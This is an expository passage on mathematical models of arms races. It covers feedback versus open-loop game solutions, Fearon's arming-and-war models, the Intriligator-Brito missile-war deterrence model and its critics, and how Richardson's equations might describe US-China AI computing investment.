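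With two or more players whose interests are not exactly opposed, the open-loop and feedback solutions generally differ, even if nothing unexpected happens and both sides could foresee the whole race at the start. Under a feedback plan, each side knows that a change in its own arms would change its rival's later purchases, whereas under an open-loop plan it takes those purchases as fixed.

Simaan and Cruz (1975) applied the feedback solution to arms races in *Formulation of Richardson's Model of Arms Race from a Differential Game Viewpoint*. A companion paper, *Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control*, shows that if costs are quadratic, as above, the best feedback strategies produce equations with the same structure as Richardson's. The modeller could then predict the coefficients from each side's costs instead of estimating them from spending. The paper suggests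 using this to assess how a large nation's aid would affect an arms race between smaller ones.

### One race solved both ways

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1987), in *Perfect equilibrium in a model of competitive arms accumulation*, solved one race under both assumptions. A slightly simplified version of their model shows where the difference comes from. The first side buys u weapons a year and a fraction δ of its stock wears out, so x′ = u − δx. It would like to be m weapons ahead of its rival, and it minimises

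∫ e^(−rt) [cu²/2 + w(y + m − x)²/2] dt.

Suppose the rival has the same costs and the same aim, and both sides start with equal stocks. Let r = 0.05, δ = 0.1, c = 1, w = 0.03 and m = 100. Their stocks then stay equal, so each side is always 100 weapons short of the lead it wants.

Suppose first that both sides commit to a path of purchases. One extra weapon reduces the penalty for the missing lead by wm = 3 a year. This benefit fades at 10% a year as the weapon wears out, and each side discounts the future at 5% a year, so the weapon is worth 3/0.15 = 20. Each side buys until the cost of the last weapon, cu, equals its worth, which gives u = 20 a year. Each stock settles where purchases replace the weapons that wear out, at 20/0.1 = 200 weapons.

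Now suppose each side sees the other's stock and responds to it. Its purchases follow the rule

u = G + ψ(y − x)

where G is what it buys when the stocks are equal and ψ is its response to each weapon of the rival's lead. If the first side adds a weapon, the rival buys ψ more a year. Since only the gap matters, each of these extra weapons costs the first side as much as one of its own is worth. Calling that value p, the yearly return on a weapon must satisfy (r + δ)p = wm − ψp, so

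p = wm/(r + δ + ψ).

The response ψ must be the best one against a rival using the same rule, which requires 3ψ² + (r + 2δ)ψ = w/c. With these numbers ψ is 0.067, so an extra weapon is worth only 3/0.217 = 13.8. Each side buys 13.8 weapons a year and settles at 138 weapons.

| | Both commit to a path | Both respond to current stocks | Both agree to stop buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases by each side per year | 20 | 13.8 | 0 |
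| Arms of each side in the long run | 200 | 138 | 0 |
| Yearly cost of purchases to each side | 200 | 96 | 0 |
| Defence coefficient (k) | 0.075 | 0.067 | – |
| Fatigue coefficient (a) | 0.175 | 0.167 | – |
| Grievance (g) | 20 | 13.8 | – |

The two sides end up with more arms when they commit to their purchases in advance, because each ignores the purchases it would provoke. When each side can respond, an extra weapon gives only a temporary lead, so both buy less. Arms are then 31% lower, and purchases cost less than half as much. In the published version, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1990) add that welfare is also higher. They recommend that countries let each other observe their weapons, since this alone would lead both to hold fewer.

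Even when the two sides can observe each other's weapons, they still buy more than is good for them. One side's gain in security is the other's loss, so both would be better off if they agreed to stop buying and let their stocks wear out. Each would be tempted to break such an agreement as long as it wanted a lead. If neither wanted one, m would be zero and both would disarm without a treaty, whether or not they could see each other's weapons.

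The case for observation also depends on how the rival would respond. If more weapons on one side made the other buy fewer, as happens against a strong rival in the contest for a prize, each side would have an extra reason to arm where its rival could see it, and openness could raise arms levels. So the recommendation requires evidence that the rival would buy more weapons in response, not fewer.

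### What changes when costs or aims change

With both sides responding, x′ = 0.067y − 0.167x + 13.8. This is Richardson's equation with each coefficient traced to a cause. The defence coefficient is ψ, which depends on how much a side minds a widening gap relative to the cost of its purchases. The fatigue coefficient is ψ + δ, and the grievance term comes from the wish for a lead. Doubling m doubles the grievance and the long-run stocks but leaves the other two coefficients unchanged.

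If the cost c doubles, k falls from 0.067 to 0.040, g from 13.8 to 7.9, and each side's stock from 138 to 79. But a also falls, from 0.167 to 0.140, because a side that finds weapons expensive closes any gap more slowly. Someone who thought of a as fatigue would probably have mistakenly raised it to represent more expensive weapons.

This particular race can't run away, because both sides care only about the difference between their stocks. If each instead wanted θ times its rival's arms plus 100, two sides that committed to their paths would have a stable equilibrium only if

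θ < 1 + δ(r + δ)c/w.

With the numbers above, the limit is 1.5. If weapons lasted twice as long, so that δ was 0.05, the limit would fall to 1.17. Durable weapons make a runaway race more likely because a side that wants superiority loses less of its stock each year and can keep adding to it.

The sides that commit to a path also appear to follow Richardson's equation, with k = 0.075, although neither is reacting to anything. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw therefore consider only the feedback version a proper foundation for his model. A positive k fitted to data could come from two fixed plans, each drawn up with the other side in mind. A shock that at first hits only one side would again help to tell the cases apart, since a committed rival would not change its purchases.

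### Adding the choice to attack

Unlike these sides, the two states in Fearon's 2011 model can use their weapons. In each period, each state decides whether to build one more unit of arms, then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. In the simplest version, arms never wear out, and an attacker wins if it has at least R times as many arms as the defender.

If conquest is valuable enough compared with the cost of arms, and the states are patient, both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. Each stops at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(R − 1), where R is the ratio of attacker's to defender's arms needed to win. If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, they stop at one unit each. If it needs 1.5 times, they stop at three, and if it needs 1.1 times, at eleven. If the slightest lead is enough, they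 never stop. The race ends because a one-unit lead becomes too small to win with as the stocks grow, whereas Richardson's sides stop because of the burden of their arms.

The prospect of a costly arms race may also cause a war before the race starts. In a version of the model where more arms improve the chance of winning but don't guarantee it, Fearon gives an example in which two states with no arms build up to three units each and stay at peace. He then makes victory depend more strongly on the balance of forces, so that the states would build up to six units each. They now prefer to fight at the outset, at even odds, rather than pay for the build-up. A forecast of arms levels alone would miss this war, because the states fight to avoid a build-up that has not yet begun.

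Fearon also considers a "greedy" state, which values conquest, facing a security seeker, which wants only to be safe. The security seeker would arm for certain if it expected the greedy state to arm, but then the greedy state would have no reason to. If the greedy state never armed, the security seeker wouldn't need to either. In equilibrium, each therefore arms only with some probability. Across Fearon's five numerical examples, the most common result by far is that the security seeker arms, the greedy state does not, and peace follows. The probability of war is at most 1.6% overall, but between 2% and 46% if both states arm in the first round.

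In one comparison, reducing the greedy state's appetite for conquest raises the risk of war from 0.6% to 1.5%, because the security seeker becomes more willing to chance not arming and is sometimes attacked. Reducing that appetite doesn't always raise the risk, since a state with little enough appetite for conquest would not attack at all.

These models leave less room for arms control than the prisoner's dilemma does. If the dilemma repeats every year, each side can deter cheating by threatening to arm again. In Fearon's model, a state that keeps an agreement while its rival cheats may not survive to punish it, so no promise can hold arms below the level needed to deter attack. Monitoring agreements can still lower that level by shortening the time in which a side could build up unseen. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw also favour monitoring, but for a different reason, since in their model nobody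 fears a surprise attack.

Arming to deter a rival may increase the arms that deterrence requires. In Fearon (2018), *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, two states again choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Fearon explains that arming to deter a rival makes peace less valuable to the state that pays for the arms. War then becomes relatively more attractive to that state, so its rival needs more arms to deter it, and the rival's extra spending has the same effect on the rival. This action-reaction process occurs even though each state knows the other's aims.

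The effect of the balance between attack and defence is less clear. In the 2011 model, an advantage for the attacker leads to more arms and often a greater risk of war. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) extends Fearon's later model and argues that a greater advantage for the attacker can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions.

### One state with one known aim

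Almost all these derivations treat a state as a single decision maker. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw describe the West as a market economy and the East as a planned one, but give both the same preferences and a government that serves its typical household. The two systems therefore face the same problem. Neither model economy includes a weapons firm that profits from new orders, although Dieter Senghaas thought that domestic pressures of this kind drove the race.

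Brito and Intriligator's own account of American strategy does not fit the assumption of a single decision maker well. For years the Air Force wanted to aim at enemy military bases, perhaps because its bombers and land-based missiles suited such targets. The Navy, whose submarine missiles suited cities, wanted to aim at cities. If each service chooses its aims to fit the weapons it already has, a model that calculates weapons from aims has cause and effect backwards.

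The welfare judgements also depend on this assumption. In the example, moving from committed paths to mutual observation saves each side more than half the cost of its purchases. That saving is a gain for the country only if c measures what the whole population gives up. A government that listened mainly to its arms industry would act as if c were lower, and would buy more than its people wanted even with no rival to provoke.

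Most of the models also assume that each side knows the other's aims. In a short extension, Fearon lets each state be either greedy or a security seeker, without its rival knowing which. Suppose both have one unit of arms, and two greedy states would stop at two. A security seeker then arms if it thinks the chance of facing a greedy rival is above a threshold, which is about 13% with the numbers from one of Fearon's earlier examples. Above that threshold, two security seekers both arm, and neither learns anything about the other's aims, because a greedy state would have done the same.

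Monitoring lowers the level at which greedy states stop arming. But it also makes each round of arming shorter and cheaper, so a peaceful state will arm on weaker suspicion.

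## Linking arms levels to the outbreak of war: the missile-war model

Richardson's equations don't include a decision to attack, as Fearon's model does, so the reader has to judge at what point, if any, the arms levels would lead to war. Lord Grey thought that great armaments led inevitably to war. Two economists calculated what each side would have left after a surprise attack and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about nuclear missiles.

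### Bankruptcy or war

Richardson took unlimited growth in arms levels as a sign of coming war. His critic Professor Piaggio thought it would have been "more natural to have taken it as bankruptcy". Richardson replied in *Arms and Insecurity* that he knew of no state that an arms race had bankrupted. He also argued that an arms race strains diplomacy so much that "the outbreak of war is felt as a relief". His third reply was that he had redefined x as threats minus cooperation.

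None of these answers gives a level of x at which war breaks out. If no race ends in bankruptcy, something must stop it earlier, but that could be a settlement or a change of government as easily as a war. The argument about relief implies that there is a breaking point, but doesn't establish where it is or why it should be the same for different leaders.

Elsewhere in the book, Richardson came closer to a usable rule by distinguishing the speed of a race from its acceleration. He thought the dangerous races were those whose yearly increases kept growing, while a race that was slowing down might end in a balance of power. This is a rule of thumb taken from a few cases, and his own evidence for a link between arms and war was thin. He found that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he suspected that they had missed some. When he compared 15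 countries' arms before the First World War with what happened to them during the war, he found no significant association. He still concluded that "what was designed as a deterrent sometimes acted instead as an irritant". Later statistical findings on arms races and war are mixed.

### The equations of a missile war

To connect arms levels with war, a model needs a rule for when a government would be willing to attack. Michael Intriligator built one by working out how a nuclear war would go. Suppose nation 1 has x missiles and nation 2 has y, and let N₁ be the number of casualties nation 1 has suffered. As Brito and Intriligator summarise the model, once a war has started

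x′ = −r₁x − f₂s₂r₂y

N₁′ = v₂(1 − s₂)r₂y

with two matching equations for nation 2. Time now runs in minutes or hours instead of years. The rates of fire, r₁ and r₂, are the fractions of its remaining missiles that each nation launches per hour, and can be anything from zero to a fixed maximum. Nation 2 aims a share s₂ of its fire at nation 1's missiles (counterforce) and the rest at its cities (countervalue). Each counterforce missile destroys f₂ of nation 1's missiles, and each countervalue missile causes v₂ casualties.

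Suppose both nations have 100 missiles left. Nation 1 is firing 50% of its stock an hour. Nation 2 is firing 20%, aiming half of those missiles at nation 1's missiles and half at its cities. If f₂ is 0.8 and v₂ is 100,000, nation 1 is losing 50 + 8 = 58 missiles an hour and suffering a million casualties an hour.

Each side's military authorities choose targets and rates of fire to get the best result at the end of the war, which depends on the missiles and casualties on both sides. Intriligator showed that the best plan is to fire at the maximum rate and then stop, without slowing gradually, and to target only enemy missiles at first and only enemy cities later.

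### Why the targets change only once

Brito and Intriligator's 1974 paper gives a proof for a more realistic version, in which missiles take time to arrive and neither side knows which of the other's silos are already empty. A missile aimed at a city causes the same expected damage whenever it is launched. A missile aimed at a silo is wasted if the silo is empty, and the chance of that can only rise as the enemy keeps firing. Firing at silos therefore becomes less valuable as the war goes on. A nation that targets both silos and cities must begin by firing at silos, and has no reason to return to them once it has switched to cities.

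For example, if every missile hits its target and a nation values hitting a loaded silo twice as much as hitting a city with one missile, it should switch from silos to cities when half the enemy's silos are empty. If the enemy stops firing before that point, the silos stop emptying, and the nation does not switch until it has targeted all of them.

The proof does not require every nation to attack both kinds of target. A nation that cares little about the enemy's missiles may attack cities from the start. The calculation assumes that the opponent will do whatever is worst for the nation making the plan, which Brito and Intriligator defend as worst-case planning. This assumption is reasonable for a contingency plan but less reliable as a forecast, because a real opponent would also care about its own losses and might hold back to limit them.

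### How many missiles must survive

The value of a first strike follows from the same equations. Suppose nation 2 fires half its missiles at nation 1's missiles before nation 1 can reply. If each missile fired destroys 0.8 of an enemy missile on average, the strike destroys 0.4 missiles for every missile nation 2 held. Nation 1 then has x − 0.4y missiles left to retaliate with.

Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, used such calculations to link missile stocks to the outbreak of war. Their definitions depend on how many missiles would survive a first strike. A nation deters its rival if it could absorb a first strike and still inflict an unacceptable number of casualties. The rival attacks if its first strike would leave the nation too few missiles to inflict them. Zagare and Kilgour (2000) quote these definitions from a later version in their book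 *Perfect Deterrence*.

Suppose that each surviving missile would kill 100,000 people, that no government would accept six million deaths, and that either would accept up to 1.2 million. Then 60 survivors deter an attack, and 12 or fewer do not. For nation 1, this gives two conditions:

nation 1 deters nation 2 if x ≥ 60 + 0.4y

nation 2 can attack nation 1 if x ≤ 12 + 0.4y.

Swapping x and y gives the conditions for the other direction. With between 12 and 60 survivors, the rival has no clear reason to attack but is not securely deterred either. In an article that Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory put online in 2022, Waddell independently describes the minimum force for deterrence as a "deterrent boundary". It equals the force needed to retaliate plus the force needed to absorb the first strike, which here are 60 and 0.4y.

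If the two nations have equal stocks, 60% of either stock survives a first strike. Each nation therefore deters the other when both have at least 100 missiles, and either can attack when both have 20 or fewer. With stocks that small, a nation that does not want war may still fire first because it expects the other to.

Once each nation has more than 100 missiles, deterrence can be mutual even if their stocks are unequal. If nation 1 has 300, deterrence is mutual as long as nation 2 has between 180 and 600. This range widens as stocks grow, so Intriligator and Brito call the region of mutual deterrence a cone.

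### Arming into peace and disarming into war

The next table shows a build-up in which nation 1 starts to arm faster, then a disarmament in equal steps. "Survivors" are the missiles each nation would have left if the other struck first.

| Nation 1's missiles | Nation 2's missiles | Nation 1's survivors | Nation 2's survivors | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Build-up* | | | | |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | Either can attack |
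| 60 | 20 | 52 | 0 | Nation 1 can attack |
| 150 | 60 | 126 | 0 | Nation 1 can attack and deters nation 2 |
| 200 | 120 | 152 | 40 | Only nation 1 deters; neither can attack |
| 220 | 200 | 140 | 112 | Mutual deterrence |
| *Disarmament* | | | | |
| 150 | 150 | 90 | 90 | Mutual deterrence |
| 90 | 90 | 54 | 54 | Neither deters; neither can attack |
| 15 | 15 | 9 | 9 | Either can attack |
| 0 | 0 | – | – | No missiles to fire |

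So both arms races and disarmament can lead to either peace or war. If nation 1 went from 150 missiles to 400 while nation 2 stayed at 150, nation 1 could destroy all of nation 2's missiles in a first strike. Disarmament is safe in this example if it stops at 100 missiles each, or if both sides somehow get from 100 to zero without passing through the levels in between.

Intriligator and Brito concluded that the build-up of the 1960s and 1970s had made war between the United States and the Soviet Union less likely. Kugler and Zagare (1990) report in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* that Intriligator and Brito suggested the two countries had followed a path much like the one in the table. At first neither could deter the other, then only the stronger could, and deterrence became mutual around 1974.

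Richardson's equations can show how two missile stocks change over time, and the missile-war model can show at which levels one side could attack. If x and y are numbers of missiles, the stable race with k = 0.3 and l = 0.2 settles at 46.4 and 28.6. A first strike by the first side would leave the second with only 10 missiles, so the first side can attack even though the equilibrium is stable. The runaway race with k = 1.2 is no safer, because the second side's stock approaches 37% of the first side's as the race grows, and it would need to exceed 40% for any of its missiles to survive a first strike. Endless growth leads to mutual deterrence only if the two stocks stay close enough in size.

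For two similar sides with k = 0.3 and a = 0.4, the outcome depends on their grievances. With grievances of 10, they settle at 100 missiles each, just enough for mutual deterrence. With grievances of 1.5, they settle at 15 each, a level at which either can attack. In the model, two friendlier nations are in greater danger, although they presumably have less reason to fight. This happens because the conditions for attack leave out motives.

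### When better missiles remove the safe region

The region of mutual deterrence exists only if each missile used in a first strike destroys, on average, fewer than one enemy missile. If each missile now carries three warheads, each aimed at a different silo and as effective as the old single warhead, a first strike destroys 1.2 missiles for every missile the attacker holds. Mutual deterrence would then require x to be at least 60 + 1.2y and y to be at least 60 + 1.2x, which is impossible because each stock would have to be larger than the other.

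The next table shows what happens to two nations with equal stocks as first strikes become more effective.

| Missiles destroyed per missile held | Deterrence is mutual from | Either can attack up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 each | 20 each |
| 0.7 | 200 each | 40 each |
| 0.9 | 600 each | 120 each |
| 1.2 | never | any number |

This is why Intriligator and Brito distinguished quantitative races, in which both sides add missiles, from qualitative races, in which the missiles improve. They argued that a qualitative race can make crises unstable, and that the large American and Soviet stocks were insurance against such improvements. If the figure rises from 0.4 to 0.7, two nations with 150 missiles each lose mutual deterrence, while two with 250 each keep it. But once the figure reaches 1, no number of missiles is enough to preserve deterrence, and adding more to both sides only gives the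 attacker more to strike with.

If only one side's first strike improves, mutual deterrence may survive with unequal numbers of missiles. For example, if nation 1's first strike destroys 1.2 missiles per missile held and nation 2's still destroys 0.4, each can deter the other when nation 1 has about 162 missiles and nation 2 about 254. In general, mutual deterrence requires the product of the two destruction rates to be less than one. This is Richardson's stability condition again, because each nation's minimum deterrent is a reaction curve.

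Zagare and Kilgour report that this kind of reasoning led most deterrence theorists to oppose more accurate missiles and missiles with several warheads. In the early Reagan years they favoured a shift to single-warhead missiles. They also opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative. A defence that stopped half of all retaliating missiles would double the number of surviving missiles needed, from 60 to 120, and the minimum equal stock, from 100 to 200.

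That argument applies to defences over cities. A defence that protected only missile silos would have the opposite effect, because fewer missiles would be lost in a first strike. Putting missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find would reduce the losses to almost nothing, and 60 missiles each would then be enough. An analyst therefore needs to know how a new weapon or defence changes the number of surviving missiles before judging whether it makes war more likely.

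### Mayer's alternatives

In *Arms Races and War Initiation* (1986), the sociologist Thomas Mayer accepted Intriligator and Brito's general approach but questioned their assumptions about when a nation attacks or is deterred and about the nature of nuclear war. He developed two sets of alternative models and drew a new map of the regions for each.

Most of these maps suggested that arms races were unlikely to produce a stable peace. In at least one of the alternatives, no combination of stocks gave mutual deterrence. If security means being able to inflict painful retribution, almost complete disarmament must be dangerous, as Intriligator and Brito had said. But Mayer's models mainly implied that mutual disarmament to moderate levels would not raise the chance of war and might well lower it.

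A small change to the example shows how easily the regions can switch places. Suppose a government in a crisis believes that war is probably coming anyway. It then compares the damage it would suffer if it struck first with the damage if it waited, instead of asking whether retaliation would be acceptable. With equal stocks and a figure of 0.4, striking first would spare it 40% of the enemy's missiles. That is 6 missiles if each side has 15, and 88 if each has 220. If the government would strike first only to eliminate at least 60 missiles, small stocks are safe, and the danger begins at 150 each. (This is an illustration, not one of Mayer's own models.)

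Which rule is right depends on what leaders believe during a crisis. A government that thinks peace is still possible has reason to consider the retaliation it would provoke, so Intriligator and Brito's rule suits it. A government that thinks the enemy is about to fire no longer expects peace, even if it holds back. The same government could move from the first belief to the second within hours, with no change in the number of missiles.

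In their reply to Mayer, *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model*, Intriligator and Brito (1986) conceded that a theoretical model's results depend entirely on its assumptions. They agreed that some of Mayer's changes reversed their conclusions, replacing the region of deterrence with the region where war starts. But they maintained that all of his results supported the main point of their article.

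The reply is convincing as an argument that an arms race can lead to either war or peace, depending on where it starts and ends, but it does not justify their stronger conclusion that the actual American-Soviet race had made war less likely. That conclusion depends on a particular rule for attack and particular figures for survivors and acceptable losses, and Mayer had shown that other plausible assumptions led to different results.

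The two sides of the debate are closer on moderate disarmament than they may seem. In the original example, cuts from 220 and 200 missiles to 110 each would leave both nations inside the region of mutual deterrence, so the cuts would be safe under Intriligator and Brito's own rule. The disagreement matters most for deeper cuts, whose safety depends on how many deaths would deter a government, which nobody knows. If 600,000 deaths were enough instead of six million, a nation would need only six surviving missiles to deter its rival, and mutual deterrence would begin at 10 missiles each instead of 100.

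### Three or more nuclear powers

The original model has only two nations, and a later version with the same title, Intriligator and Brito (1987), is also confined to "a bipolar world". But in 1981 they had argued that the spread of nuclear weapons could, under specified conditions, make nuclear war less likely. According to Kugler and Zagare's summary of the reasoning, a few countries with small stocks may be tempted to attack, but as more countries acquire large stocks, the chance of war eventually approaches zero.

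Wolfson (1987), in *A theorem on the existence of zones of initiation and deterrence*, examined when the regions exist. He gave a two-nation case with no region of deterrence, where the region in which war starts occupies the middle of the map, as in the example with 1.2. For more than two nations, he found conditions that guarantee a region of deterrence and showed that they become less plausible as more nations join.

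For example, suppose each nation must have 60 missiles left after a joint attack by all the others, and each missile fired destroys an average of 0.4 enemy missiles. Two equal nations then need 100 missiles each. Three need 300 each, because a joint attack would destroy 80% of the victim's stock. With four, no stock is large enough, because a joint attack would destroy 1.2 missiles for each one the victim held.

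Wolfson noted that a region of deterrence may still exist when his conditions fail, but nobody can assume that it does. He added that examples without one are easy to construct if there are enough nations and their missiles are effective enough against other missiles. In *Do Zones of Deterrence Exist?* (1992), he applied the result to China's arrival as a military superpower and concluded that deterrence was unlikely to remain even as effective as it had been between the Americans and the Soviets.

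The number of missiles each nation needs depends on whether its rivals would attack together. If each had to fear only one attacker at a time, 100 missiles would be enough however many nations there were. A third nation might even discourage an attack. Suppose three nations have 100 missiles each, and one fires 50 at a rival. The third could then destroy 40 of the attacker's remaining 50, leaving it with 10, too few to deter the third nation. A nation that foresaw this would have another reason not to attack, even if it could defeat its rival.

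In *Double deterrence*, Zagare (2023) considers one defender facing two challengers. In the example, if the challengers did not fear each other, each would need about 124 missiles, and the defender would need about 159 to survive an attack by both. If a treaty limited all three to 124, the defender would have only about 25 missiles left after a joint attack. Equal limits may therefore be unsafe when two of the three might act together.

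### Accidents and false alarms

In these models, governments start wars on purpose, after comparing the losses they expect. Zagare and Kilgour note that many deterrence theorists, including Intriligator and Brito, regard accidental war as the greater danger. If two large arsenals make a deliberate attack irrational, the remaining risk must come mostly from mistakes.

Some of that risk may grow with the number of missiles. Suppose each missile has a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accidental launch that starts a war. If two nations have 15 missiles each, the chance of such a war within 50 years is about 1.5%. If they have 225 each, it is about 20%. The real risk is unknown and probably depends more on how quickly the missiles are meant to be fired than on how many there are. Still, a government that added missiles to get safely inside the region of mutual deterrence could lower the risk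 of a deliberate attack but raise the risk of an accidental war.

Large stocks may, however, make a false alarm less likely to start a war. A nation with 200 missiles facing 220 can wait to see whether a reported attack is real, because it would still have 112 missiles left if it was. If a first strike instead destroyed 1.2 missiles for each one the attacker holds, the nation could lose its whole arsenal by waiting, so it would have a strong reason to fire as soon as its radar showed an attack.

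Brito and Intriligator's 1974 version allows for the time missiles take to arrive, which lets a nation that detects an attack launch its own missiles before they are destroyed. A policy of launching on warning can restore deterrence even when missiles are very effective against silos, as long as the warning system works and the attacker knows it. But a faulty warning may start the war that the policy was meant to prevent. According to Zagare and Kilgour, deterrence theorists generally oppose launching on warning for this reason, and want backup systems for command and communication.

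The size of the stocks also determines how bad a war would be. If every missile hit a city, a war with 225 missiles on each side would kill fifteen times as many people as one with 15. Expected deaths would fall only if the larger stocks made war less than one fifteenth as likely. The conditions for deterrence test whether a rational government would attack, so they cannot show whether larger stocks would reduce the chance of war by that much.

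Trager, Daniel Bressler and Allan Dafoe include the harm done by war in a model of arming and attack. States are best off when defence has a large advantage, because cheap arms are then enough to keep the peace. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. States do worst in between, where they must pay for large arsenals to deter an attack. A policy that only minimised the chance of war could therefore leave them worse off than one that also counted the cost of arms and the harm done by fighting. A nuclear war would be shorter and less destructive in this way only if the first strike prevented most of the retaliation.

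### Reasons to fight, and reasons not to

Zagare and Kilgour point out that the missile-war model assumes nations have an incentive to attack. In the model, a nation holds back only because of the losses it expects, and goes to war whenever those losses are acceptable. This is hard to reconcile with the Cold War. On the path Intriligator and Brito describe, the United States spent years in a position to attack the Soviet Union but did not.

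The usual explanation for why the United States did not attack is that it was content with the existing order. Kugler and Zagare reply that this does not explain why the Soviet Union did not attack China. At the height of their quarrel, the Soviet Union could have destroyed China's small arsenal, and China could hardly have expected American help. If the Americans needed to deter the Soviets, the Soviets were presumably not content with the existing order. Kugler and Zagare conclude that, under the model, luck is the best explanation for the lack of war.

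Another explanation is that a government needs a positive reason to start a nuclear war, and the Soviet leaders did not have a strong enough one. They might have feared fallout or a long conventional war with a huge country, or been unsure whether a strike would work. If so, the regions would show where an attack is possible, and forecasting war would require separate evidence about what each side stood to gain.

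This repair also weakens the other half of the theory. If nations often refrain from attacking rivals they could safely attack, peace between two nations that deter each other is not good evidence that deterrence caused it. Kugler and Zagare make a similar point about the long peace after 1945. Before 1914, people could have credited alliances and the balance of power with keeping the peace.

Kugler and Zagare prefer a theory in which leaders compare what they would gain from a war with what they would lose by giving way. In this theory, large absolute losses do not guarantee peace, and the danger is greatest when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant power, because both sides think they could win. In the missile-war model, by contrast, two equal and very large arsenals are the safest case. Kugler and Zagare's evidence comes from wars in which the two sides did not both have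 nuclear weapons, and only half of the recorded transitions between major powers led to a major war. No two nuclear powers have fought an all-out war, so neither theory has been directly tested in the cases where they differ most.

Intentions and information can matter more than arms levels. *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* (1988) models conflict as a series of decisions and finds that arms races are neither necessary nor sufficient for war or for peace. Two rivals that both want to avoid violence may still fight if they are unsure of each other's aims, and a preference for force does not rule out a peaceful settlement. In some circumstances, the lack of an arms race can lead to violence.

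Zagare and Kilgour mention that a state that cannot deter its rival might also give way before a war starts, adjusting its policies to suit the stronger side. The imbalance would then have decided the dispute without a missile being fired. Someone who tested the model only against a list of wars would count this as a failed prediction, even though the threat of attack had worked as the calculation implied.

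## Writing the equations for AI rivals

Anyone who writes x′ = ky − ax + g for two AI rivals must first decide what x and y measure and whose levels they are. AI has no obvious unit like the missile, which is easy to count and lets two nuclear powers compare their stocks. The available figures limit both choices.

### What x and y could measure

Computing capacity is the closest counterpart to a stock of arms. The International Energy Agency put American data-centre capacity at 52 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and Chinese capacity at 28, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. But many data centres do little AI work, and some chips do more computing per gigawatt than others. The research group Epoch AI counts AI chips instead, converting them into equivalents of one Nvidia model. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle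 together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Capital spending, the money companies put into buildings and equipment, is a yearly flow like Richardson's defence budgets. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's expects the six largest American builders to spend over $785 billion in 2026. Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, up from about $65 billion in 2025.

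Companies publish these figures every quarter, but they count different things. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft includes certain leases and equipment it has not yet paid for, while Google's parent company reports only cash payments. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Meta owns just 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings. Spending can also rise faster than capacity. Alibaba's spending grew by 60% in a year, partly because chip components became more expensive, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (Rao, 2026), a report on the company's results.

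Benchmark scores come closer to measuring what the AI can do, which is what a rival worries about. But a percentage score cannot exceed 100, so it can't represent a runaway race. Converting scores to an open-ended scale solves this, but the choice of scale may then determine the result. If a capability x rises by one unit a year, 2ˣ doubles every year, so the same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other.

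Military AI budgets would fit Richardson's subject best, but armed forces buy much of their AI inside aircraft, intelligence systems and cloud contracts. The modeller has to decide how much of each purchase to count. A commercial AI model may also add to a country's military strength without appearing in its defence budget.

The two sides of the equation may need different measures. According to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, Google's data-centre building did not speed up noticeably until more than a year after ChatGPT appeared and Google declared an internal "Code Red". If the speed-up was a reaction, Google was responding to a rival's product, so k would be in dollars per unit of capability.

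### States or companies

Companies build most AI, but governments control exports and may treat AI as a national contest. A rough calculation shows why the choice of actors matters. The four largest American spenders (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) spent $416 billion in 2025 and plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. The research firm Rhodium Group expects AI spending by 13 Chinese companies to rise by 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). That implies they spent about $69 billion in 2025.

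If the whole American increase of $314 billion was a reaction to Chinese spending, which averaged about $104 billion over the two years, k would have to be 3 per year even with no fatigue. That is ten times Richardson's estimate for Germany in the 1930s. If the Chinese increase of about $70 billion was a reaction to American spending, l would need to be only 0.12. A model with states as actors therefore explains the American build-up less well than the Chinese one. American companies might be reacting mainly to each other or to their customers.

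States can also use export controls to directly restrict what a rival can buy. Richardson's equations leave this out, because in his model one side's arms only make the other arm faster. According to Rao, Alibaba's chief executive said in November 2026 that changes in computing policy around the world might lead the company to lower its long-term targets for computing capacity. A modeller would have to represent export controls with a separate negative term or a ceiling on how fast y can grow.

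### What the coefficients would stand for

| Coefficient | Possible meaning for AI | Nearest measured counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| k, l | How fast a side adds spending or capacity for each unit its rival has | None |
| a, b, if x and y are capacity | Ageing of chips, and the cost of running them | Service life of servers |
| a, b, if x and y are spending | Strain on cash and credit | Free cash flow, but not its effect on later spending |
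| g, h | Expected profit and national ambition | Sales forecasts and orders, for profit only |

Chip ageing is the easiest to estimate. Google generally expects its servers to last six years, and Amazon has shortened the expected life of some of its servers to five. If a roughly constant share of the stock wears out each year, these lifetimes add about 0.17 to 0.2 per year to a. The lifetimes are accounting estimates, though, and a company may replace a working chip early because a newer one is much better.

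Financial strain is visible but has not yet reduced American spending. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion, yet they still expect to spend more in 2027. Tencent expects its spending to stay near its peak through 2027 and then probably decline, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. The company attributes the change partly to smaller advance payments once it has secured long-term contracts, so a falling budget would partly reflect the timing of bills and would not necessarily be a sign of fatigue.

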